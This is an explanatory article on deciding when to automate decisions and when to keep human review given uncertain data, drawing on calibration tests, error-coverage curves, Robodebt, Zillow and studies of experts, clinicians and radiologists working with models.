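# When to automate a decision and when to keep human judgement, given uncertain data

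## Background: decisions, automation and uncertain data

Decision automation is the use of machines to make choices that people used to make, such as which card payments a bank lets through, which patients a ward checks first or when a weather service warns a town. In the strict sense, an automated decision takes effect without a person considering the individual case. Many decisions are shared between a model and a reviewer. A model is any system that turns data into a score, forecast, classification or recommendation, from a simple formula to a large language model. A reviewer is the person who decides or checks an individual case. Because the data are rarely complete or exact, the model's output is sometimes wrong, and whoever designs the arrangement has to decide how much to leave to the model despite its errors.

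### Prediction, judgement and decision

A fraud model can estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent. This prediction is not enough to decide whether to block the payment, because the decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would cause.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) present an economic theory of how cheap prediction affects decision-making. They use "judgement" to mean the part of a decision that prediction does not supply, which is working out what each action would be worth in each situation that might arise. For example, a bank that is certain whether a payment is honest or fraudulent can approve or refuse it accordingly. It needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer, and how much by letting a thief through, only when it is unsure.

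Suppose the model gives a $300 payment a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it costs the bank $30 on average. If turning away an honest customer costs $20 in goodwill and phone calls, blocking costs an average of 90% of that, or $18, and the bank should block. If turning one away costs $50, blocking costs an average of $45 and the bank should approve, even though the prediction is the same.

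The decision-maker picks the action *x* with the highest expected value of *u*(*x*, *θ*), where *θ* is the true state of the world. Prediction supplies the probabilities of *θ*, and judgement supplies *u*. Made-up figures can illustrate a result of the model that Agrawal and colleagues build on this. Suppose there are two equally likely states, a safe action that always pays 5, and a risky one that pays either 10 or −5 in each state, with even odds. Someone who knows neither the state nor the payoffs takes the safe 5. A perfect prediction of the state doesn't change that choice, since the risky action still averages only 2.5. Free and perfect judgement without prediction raises the expected payoff to 6.25, because the risky action is sometimes better in both states. With both prediction and judgement, the expected payoff is 7.5.

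Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do this kind of judgement. Decisions can still be automated, because once somebody has worked out the payoffs for a whole class of payments, the bank can write them into a rule and apply it a million times. A person's judgement can therefore enter long before the individual case comes up, and the person who supplies it need not be the one who reads the output. In their other example, from radiology, a machine might give a liver mass a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Somebody still has to weigh a biopsy against leaving the mass alone, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether that should be the radiologist or someone later in the process.

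People ordinarily use "human judgement" more loosely, to mean reading a situation as well as valuing its outcomes. The difference between reading and valuing matters when a reviewer overrules a model. A bank clerk who releases a flagged payment may think the 10% is wrong, or may accept it and care more about the customer.

### Four stages and five roles

A system can also automate only part of a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

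A tornado warning in the United States passes through all four stages, and machines do most of the work in every stage except choosing the action. Radars and satellites gather most of the information automatically, though volunteer spotters still report what they see. Computer models do much of the analysis. One of them, the Warn-on-Forecast System, can give up to two hours' notice of a tornado, according to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026), and it moved to the National Weather Service for demonstration use in 2025. Human forecasters still decide whether to issue a warning, and they issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency. Software then sends each warning to phones and broadcasters.

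The third stage can be automated to different degrees. Engineers have graded these degrees since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history to present-day AI agents. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, includes a version of the scale. The ten levels can be grouped into five roles for the person, shown here for a storm warning.

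| The person | What the system does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| decides alone | offers no help with the choice | no warning goes out |
| decides with advice | lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one | no warning goes out |
| approves | prepares the warning and waits for consent | no warning goes out |
| can veto | announces the warning, then sends it after a set time | the warning goes out |
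| is absent | sends the warning, and may or may not report it afterwards | the warning goes out |

The distinction between approving and vetoing matters most. The two roles can look alike on an organisation chart, and the same forecaster may do either at the same screen. But if the forecaster is distracted, a warning that needs approval is delayed, while one that goes out unless vetoed is issued unchecked. If nobody reviews the warning before the time for a veto runs out, the decision is automated, even if it is officially a human one.

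AI agents are software that carries out tasks with many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a newer list of roles for the people who use them: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant, for instance, offers expertise or preferences when the agent asks but does not steer the work. The paper's main claim, which applies well beyond agents, is that how much a system does without a person is a design choice, separate from how capable the system is. A developer can make a very able agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. Better models therefore do not settle what role the person should have. The person's own work also changes as the machine takes over more stages, which is why Parasuraman and colleagues made the effect on human performance their main test of a design,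 with the machine's reliability and the consequences of errors second.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

**Noise** is the uncertainty that remains however good the model is, because the available data do not fully determine the outcome. For example, two payments can match in every recorded detail, including amount, shop and hour, when only one is fraudulent. **Model ignorance** is uncertainty that more or better training data could reduce. A fraud model trained on a dozen payments from Iceland has little basis for scoring another one.

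The technical names for noise and model ignorance are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) stresses that a single probability does not distinguish between them. A fraud score of 50% may be based on thousands of similar payments, half of them fraudulent, or on almost no similar payments. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) recommends reducing model ignorance by collecting more data where the training set was sparse. More of the same data does not reduce noise, but a different source, such as a more reliable clinical test, might.

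The border between the two moves with the data. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, use a rolling die to show it. For someone who records nothing about the throw, the result is pure noise. For someone who could measure every position and rotation, there would be no noise left. They make the point exact with a standard identity. Write *Y* for the outcome, *x* for the recorded inputs and *Z* for a fact that nobody recorded:

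Var(*Y* | *x*) = E[Var(*Y* | *x*, *Z*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *x*, *Z*]), with both outer terms taken over *Z* given *x*.

The left side is the noise that remains given the model's inputs, and the last term is the part of it that knowing *Z* would remove. For example, payments with a 50% fraud score have a variance of 0.25. Suppose half of these customers are travelling, and the true chance of fraud is 10% for them and 90% for the others. Knowing who is travelling then cuts the variance to 0.09. Nearly two thirds of the noise that seemed irreducible came from not knowing this, and a clerk who has just spoken to the customer may know it.

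**Measurement error** is a gap between what the data record and what is true. It can affect a model's inputs, as when a blurred image is used in place of a sharp one, or the outcomes from which the model learns. Errors in outcomes need not cancel out, even when they are random. If 2% of payments are fraudulent and clerks mislabel 5% of both fraudulent and legitimate payments, the records will show 6.8% as fraud, made up of 1.9% marked correctly and 4.9% marked wrongly. A model trained on those records will learn a fraud rate more than three times the true one. Gruber and colleagues show that a larger sample does not remove this bias, and that the bias grows as the two classes become more unequal in size. Trained people also mislabel and disagree. Gruber and colleagues cite a study in which experts at different institutes sorted the same survey answers into occupations and agreed 57% of the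 time.

**Missing data** are values, or whole cases, that were never recorded. They do the most harm when the gaps depend on the outcome. For example, official tornado statistics compare warnings with spotters' observations and surveys of storm damage. A tornado that crosses empty grassland unseen and does no damage can go unrecorded, and a correct warning for it would look like a false alarm. Most statistical software discards incomplete cases by default. This is safe for prediction only if, among cases with the same inputs, the chance of a gap does not depend on the outcome.

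**Shift** is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it now receives. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in the spring of 2020 from a widely used model that flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and 21% three weeks after them. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan turned the alerts off that April after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The count does show that the model was scoring a different population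 from the one it had scored that winter.

These categories overlap. Gruber and colleagues warn against treating total uncertainty as a simple sum of noise and uncertainty about the model. A sudden change in a hospital's mix of patients can also bring new measurement errors and gaps in the data.

### Calibration, false alarms and misses

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out true. Analysts check calibration by grouping past cases by stated probability and counting how many in each group turned out true. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and it is a poor measure of how informative a forecast is. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help people decide whether to take an umbrella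 on a particular day.

Acting on a probability means turning it into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to issue a warning. That decision can lead to a false alarm, when no event follows a warning, or a miss, when an event occurs without one. For a given quality of forecast, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A forecaster who warns at a 20% chance of a tornado instead of 40% will miss fewer tornadoes but issue more false alarms.

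Weather services publish targets for both false alarms and missed events. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) found that the US service had met its false-alarm goal in nine of the last twelve years but consistently fell short of its goals for the share of tornadoes detected and for warning time. This could be because the service holds back doubtful warnings, or equally because the false-alarm goal was easier to meet. Canada's national target is to detect at least half of tornadoes, according to the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025).

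False alarms are unavoidable when the event being detected is rare, as the FAA chapter points out. At a bank where one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that catches 99% of frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of honest payments would flag 99 frauds and 999 honest payments out of 100,000. About 91% of its alarms would be false, and the FAA chapter warns that people start to ignore such alarms or turn them off.

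### Does uncertainty call for a person?

One rule of thumb is to leave decisions to people when the data are uncertain. The FAA chapter states it for aviation, where a system should only suggest actions when uncertainty and risk are greater, and high levels of automation should be kept for tasks with little of either. The opposing rule, drawn from many comparisons of experts with formulas, is to keep people out of individual decisions when the data are noisy, because they do worse than a simple formula. For a payment with a 50% fraud score, the first rule would leave the decision to a person and the second would leave it to a formula.

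## Measuring how uncertain the data and the output are

A payment with a 50% fraud score could go to a clerk or a formula. The right choice depends on how accurate the score is and why it is not closer to 0% or 100%. An analyst should check the data first, because testing a model's output cannot reveal an error that is also in the test data. The data do not have to be perfect. *Uncertainty, Data Quality, and Decision Thresholds*, a set of lecture notes on machine learning, suggests asking whether the decision is reliable enough and what happens when it isn't.

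### Tracing the data

Tracing the data means writing down, for each field the decision uses, what it measures, who recorded it, over what period, and what the system fills in when it is missing. Stand-ins, which are figures that measure something close to what the decision needs, require the most attention because they can be correct and still lead to a wrong decision.

The Australian government scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used estimates in place of actual income. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The government had the fortnightly earnings that recipients had declared and the totals that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. When the two didn't match and the recipient did not explain the difference, software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and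 treated the result as the person's real income.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging spreads the earnings across all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 without pay. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights and bills the person A$5,850, although they owe nothing.

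The yearly total in this example is correct, but averaging it gives the wrong income for individual fortnights. The average understates income in the working fortnights by as much in total as it overstates it in the others. These errors do not cancel out because people tend to claim benefits when they are earning little, so the department mostly applied the average where it was too high.

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. The overview describes several gaps in the records that the system filled with an assumption.

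| What the decision needed | What the department had | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| income in each fortnight | a total for a longer period | equal pay every fortnight |
| the dates worked | a period named by the employer, sometimes just the tax year | work throughout that period |
| the recipient's explanation | contact from about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots | silence meant there was nothing to correct |
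| one record for each job | employer names that did not always match | two names meant two jobs, so it counted some earnings twice |

Some people logged on and confirmed that the yearly total was right, but nobody warned them that the software would then spread it over the whole period.

Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, checked the assumption that people earned the same amount every fortnight against government records and described the results on the website Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over a tax year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 90% of the people with variable incomes had periods when they earned at least A$100 a fortnight more or less than their average.

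The department could have run a similar check before it started. In earlier years its officers had reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year by hand, asking employers for exact pay details when they needed them. Comparing averaged income with real fortnightly income in a few hundred of those files would have shown how often averaging produced a false debt. Instead, the department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

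Checking that the software followed its rules would not have prevented this. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". But that information could not establish a debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in a year could have earned anything from nothing to A$26,000 in a particular fortnight, so the yearly total is a reason to ask for payslips but not to demand money. Adding staff would not have been enough either. In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, officers also raised debts from the tax data when people failed to reply.

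The people who approve a system need to see the trace too. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the basis for the assumptions and inputs behind such measures, including where the data came from.

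### Testing calibration

Once the data have passed their checks, the analyst can test the model's probabilities on held-out cases, which are past cases with known outcomes that were not used to build the model. A model can fit chance patterns in its training cases, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

Suppose that in 200 held-out cases the model gives its answer a probability of about 90%, and that 160 of those answers are right. The observed rate is 80%. For a rate *p* in *n* cases, the 95% interval is approximately

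*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here is 80% plus or minus 5.5 points, or roughly 74% to 86%. The stated 90% lies well outside it. The model is overconfident, and an organisation that automated these cases expecting one error in ten would get about two. If the analyst had only 20 cases, with 16 right, the interval would run from about 62% to 98% and the test would settle nothing. Narrowing it to two points either way takes around 1,500 cases.

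This kind of overconfidence is easy to correct. The analyst can relabel 90% as 80%, or fit a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies, and then check the corrected figures on further held-out cases.

Analysts often summarise calibration as the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases in each group. This average can hide a large gap in one group. Suppose the same model gave a probability of 60% in another 800 cases and was right in 60% of them. Its average gap over all 1,000 cases would be only two points, even though the gap is ten points in the cases an organisation would be most likely to automate.

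Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. A model might be right in 180 of 200 cases scored at 90%, which matches the score exactly. But it might have been right for 141 of 150 domestic payments (94%) and only 39 of 50 foreign ones (78%). The analyst should therefore repeat the test for any group of cases that differs in its data or in the harm an error would cause.

### Errors and coverage

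A calibrated model may still be useless for deciding which cases to automate. Imagine two models that each get 800 of 1,000 cases right. Model A gives every answer a probability of 80%. Model B gives 600 of its answers a probability of 95%, and 570 of those are right. It gives the other 400 a probability of 57.5%, and 230 of those are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only model B separates its safer answers from its riskier ones.

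A curve of error against coverage, the share of cases that the model answers, shows the difference. To draw it, the analyst ranks the held-out cases by the model's confidence, lets the model answer only the top 10%, then the top 20% and so on, and plots the error rate among the answered cases each time.

| Share of cases answered | Errors, model A | Errors, model B | Errors if all mistakes came last |
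|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Model A's curve is flat, so the 400 cases it sends to a reviewer are no better than a random selection and contain about 80 of its 200 errors. The 400 cases that model B sends contain 170 of its errors. How many cases to send depends on what errors and reviews cost, which is a separate calculation.

Using the curve can change which model is the better choice. A third model that is right 85% of the time, but equally confident in every answer, beats model B if the models have to answer every case. If a reviewer can take 40% of the cases, the third model makes three times as many errors as model B on the other 60%.

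Recalibration does not improve a flat curve, because it changes the probabilities without changing the order of the cases. Improving the order requires a better model or new information that separates easy cases from hard ones.

### Telling noise from model ignorance

Cases at the uncertain end of the curve may be uncertain because the data are noisy or because the model has learned too little. One way to tell is to train the model on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and measure the error on the same held-out cases each time. If the error is still falling at the end, more data will probably help. If it levelled off early, either the remaining error is mostly noise or the model is too simple to use what the data contain. Trying a more flexible model helps distinguish between these explanations.

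That check describes the data as a whole. For a single case, the analyst can train several copies of the model on different random samples of the training data and compare their answers. Say that five copies all give one payment a 50% chance of being fraudulent, and that they give another payment 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average is 50% for both. Writing *p*ᵢ for each copy's probability and *p̄* for the average,

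*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of the *p*ᵢ

For the first payment this is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and for the second it is 0.25 = 0.17 + 0.08. The last term measures disagreement among the copies. It accounts for about a third of the uncertainty about the second payment, which suggests that the training data contained few payments like it.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because copies trained on the same flawed records can all make the same mistake. The split is therefore an estimate that tends to understate ignorance about kinds of cases missing from the training data.

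To reduce model ignorance, the organisation can label more cases of the kind that the model handles badly, and keep those cases away from full automation in the meantime. Reducing noise requires a different kind of information. Robodebt's uncertainty about fortnightly income was noise, which a few payslips would have removed but more yearly totals would not have reduced. A reviewer who sees only the same record as the model cannot remove the noise. If the organisation cannot reasonably get new information of the right kind, it has to choose the action with the lowest expected loss and accept some errors.

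### When the cases change

All of these tests assume that future cases will resemble the held-out ones. Zillow, an American property website, ran into trouble with that assumption when it started buying houses, aiming to make light repairs and resell them within months. The price it could afford to offer depended on a forecast of the resale price. In 2021 it found that it had paid more for many houses than it expected to sell them for. It wrote down their value by about $304 million in one quarter, and in November it announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company expected. Zillow was also buying houses much faster than before, which made the loss larger whatever its cause.

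A made-up example shows how a sound forecast can fail in this way. Suppose a company's resale forecasts are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, and the company offers enough below the forecast to leave a margin of 4%. It will lose money on about 21% of houses. If the market then cools and houses sell for an average of 5% less than forecast, it will lose money on about 58% of them. Buying 1,000 houses would shrink the average of the independent errors to less than 0.2%, but the 5% error that all the houses share would remain.

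The company's offers can also affect which houses it buys. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, and some know about a problem, such as a damp basement, that the model has no record of. A forecast may therefore be calibrated for all the houses in a city but too high for the ones the company buys.

Robodebt's planners overlooked a similar difference. The 20,000 files that officers used to review each year had the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, about 14 times as many per year. The Royal Commission's overview concludes that officials seem to have expected the remaining files to contain plenty of debt too, even though the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money.

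Some shifts are easy to correct. If fraud becomes more common but fraudulent payments look the same as before, the analyst can convert each score to odds and multiply by the ratio of the new overall odds of fraud to the old. For example, a payment with a score of 20% has odds of 0.25. If the overall fraud rate rises from 2% to 4%, its odds become about 0.51 and its probability of fraud about 34%. If thieves have changed their methods, this correction fails and the model needs new labelled cases.

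An analyst can look for shift before launch by splitting the data by date, building the model on older cases and testing it on the newest. A random split mixes past and future cases, so the test contains no conditions that were absent from training. Testing the whole decision is better still. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, review computer models of physical systems, such as machines, that are kept up to date with sensor data. They observe that developers commonly judge the component models by their offline accuracy, even though errors can spread from one component to the next once they work together. A company that buys houses could test its whole decision by replaying a past year of offers and counting the profit or loss. A replay covers only changes that have already happened,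 so checking has to continue after launch.

### How current language models do

The same tests apply to large language models, but these models usually don't give a probability with their answers, so an analyst can instead measure how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a wide range of subjects and reports a "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

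The rates varied widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers of any model, so a model can be among the best at answering questions but poor at declining the ones it will get wrong.

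These figures give points on a curve of error against coverage. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest. It therefore answered about 63% of the questions, and about 7% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 50%, and about 4% of its answers were wrong. If Carbon had guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, it would have answered 83% of the questions, and 30% of its answers would have been wrong.

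A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model's answers trustworthy. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the original version of the test, reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 got 39% right with a rate of 81%. Of the answers each model gave, about 58% of Haiku's and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but it also gave far fewer correct answers.

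Another way to measure uncertainty in the output is to ask the same thing several times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when each had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

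These models still get 2% to 4% of individual answers wrong, not 14%. The lower figure means that one correct answer is weak evidence that the model will handle the next, very similar case. The rates will not apply directly to ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had already answered wrongly. It may be more useful to know where the errors occurred. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. An organisation whose process reads both typed forms and photographs should measure errors on the two separately.

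Agreement across repeated tries can also serve as a confidence score, which the analyst can calibrate in the usual way. However, it catches only errors that vary between tries. A model that misreads a gauge the same way every time will get a high confidence score.

An organisation can also ask a language model how confident it is. Neither the model's rate of guessing nor the consistency of its answers shows whether the probability it states is calibrated. Before acting on answers marked "90% sure", the organisation should collect a couple of hundred of them from its own work and count how many are right. It should repeat the count whenever the supplier replaces the model.

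## Finding out whether a person adds anything

Tests of calibration and coverage show where a model is likely to go wrong, but not whether a person would do better on the same cases. A clerk who takes over the doubtful payments may make more mistakes than the model. The clerk is most likely to help if they have information that the model lacks.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for more than seventy years. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining the data about a case. In the clinical method, a person thinks the data over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure combines them.

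In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. Kahneman and Klein (2009) recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the experts had.

Later reviews found a smaller but persistent advantage for mechanical prediction. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, the two were about equally accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies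 of mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. When the formula and the expert are equally accurate, there is still a reason to use the formula if it costs less.

The formula does better partly because it always gives the same answer for the same data. Suppose that 70% of payments with a certain pattern are fraudulent, and nothing else in the record separates the fraudulent ones from the honest ones. A rule that calls all of them fraudulent will be right 70% of the time. A clerk who tries to pick out the honest ones, and calls 30% of the payments honest because of irrelevant details, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the pattern always meant fraud, the clerk would soon learn to treat every case alike, but mixed outcomes can lead people to see meaningful differences in the records where there are none.

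When a model correctly scores a payment at 50%, a clerk who sees only the same record will be right half the time, and so will the rule.

Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg demonstrated the inconsistency of clinicians' judgements. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, estimating how much weight that person gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no information about the patients that the clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's own weights consistently.

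### When intuition is trustworthy

Some experts have reliable intuition. Klein spent much of his career studying them, while Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition failed. They expected to disagree when they wrote their article together, but they agreed that reliable intuition requires an environment predictable enough for its cues to help predict what will happen, and that the person must have had a chance to learn those regularities.

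Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had seen many babies and had found out soon afterwards which ones were ill.

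Kahneman's own early job met both conditions less well. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he was as confident as ever about the next candidate. So an organisation shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence of skill.

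A fraud clerk's feedback is one-sided. If the clerk releases a fraudulent payment, the customer will probably complain within weeks. If the clerk blocks a legitimate one, the customer may just pay with another card, and the clerk never hears about it. So a clerk can learn to catch more fraud without learning how many honest customers they turn away.

When both conditions are met, a person's judgement is worth having, but it isn't necessarily better than a model's. A model can learn the same regularities if somebody records the cues. The nurses had an advantage over any formula of the time because nobody had recorded the cues they used.

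### What a person can add

**Private information** means relevant facts that the reviewer has and the model lacks. A reviewer can get it by talking to a customer, examining a patient or visiting a house. Reviewers can also notice that the model's inputs are wrong, such as when a benefits officer sees a payslip that contradicts an averaged income.

A person can also judge what the outcomes are worth. For example, a clerk might release a doubtful payment because the customer is stranded abroad and a refusal would do far more harm than usual. Working out such values takes time and effort, as Agrawal and colleagues stress, so it makes sense to do it in advance only for situations that come up often. In a rare situation, someone may have to do it on the spot.

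Two studies of people overruling models had very different results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) looked at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score calculated from county records. Because of a technical fault, the software had shown some workers the wrong scores. The workers had heard the calls, which the model did not use, and they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

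Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test increased the time that new employees stayed by about 15%. Managers could hire against its recommendations, but the more often they did so, the sooner their new employees tended to leave. Although the managers had met the applicants, using their own impressions to overrule the test made their choices worse on average.

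These results are compatible. The call workers had evidence that bore directly on the risk, and the scores had a real fault for them to notice. Managers may have been following impressions that had little to do with who would stay. Neither study measures everything that matters, though. The hotline study compares workers' decisions with corrected scores, which are only estimates of risk to a child, and a manager might reasonably have wanted something other than a long-serving employee. To tell whether its reviewers are helping, an organisation therefore has to look at how the overridden cases turned out, rather than how many there were.

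### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured what radiologists know that an AI model doesn't, and what happens when they see its output. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and gave the probability of various abnormalities. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

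Radiologists in the experiment saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung is more likely to be cancer if the patient has had no cough.

Most of the radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how the same person's opinion of the same X-ray changes.

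Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The panel had read the clinical histories, which may have raised the scores of radiologists who had read them too.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of a radiologist's unaided reading and the AI's probability would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so each contained information the other lacked. Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict by 4%.

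The average conceals gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Someone who combined the evidence correctly could not lose on average from seeing more of it, because they would give an uninformative score no weight. Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses by fitting this equation to the repeated readings:

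log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds before)

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. A person who uses the AI correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and measures that strength after taking into account what they already know. The radiologists failed to do this in two ways.

They gave the AI too little weight, with estimates of 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Underweighting wastes information, but it can't explain why the AI made some readings worse, since a person who moves only part of the way towards the right answer still gets closer to it.

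They also treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 40%, then learns that the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, it looks like further evidence of disease, and with the estimated weights the radiologist would go up to about 50%. But the AI's estimate reflects the same shadow. If only 35% of past X-rays that this radiologist had put at 40% and the AI at 30% showed the abnormality, the radiologist should have gone down slightly, to 35%.

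There was no average gain because smaller losses in most readings almost cancelled out larger gains in the rest. In about 25% of readings, treating the AI as independent evidence would move a radiologist in the right direction and not too far. Seeing the AI in these cases reduced the average gap from the panel by 9.5 percentage points. In 52% of readings, the direction was right but the move could be too large, and the gap grew by 3.2 points. In the remaining 22%, the direction was wrong and the gap grew by 4.2 points.

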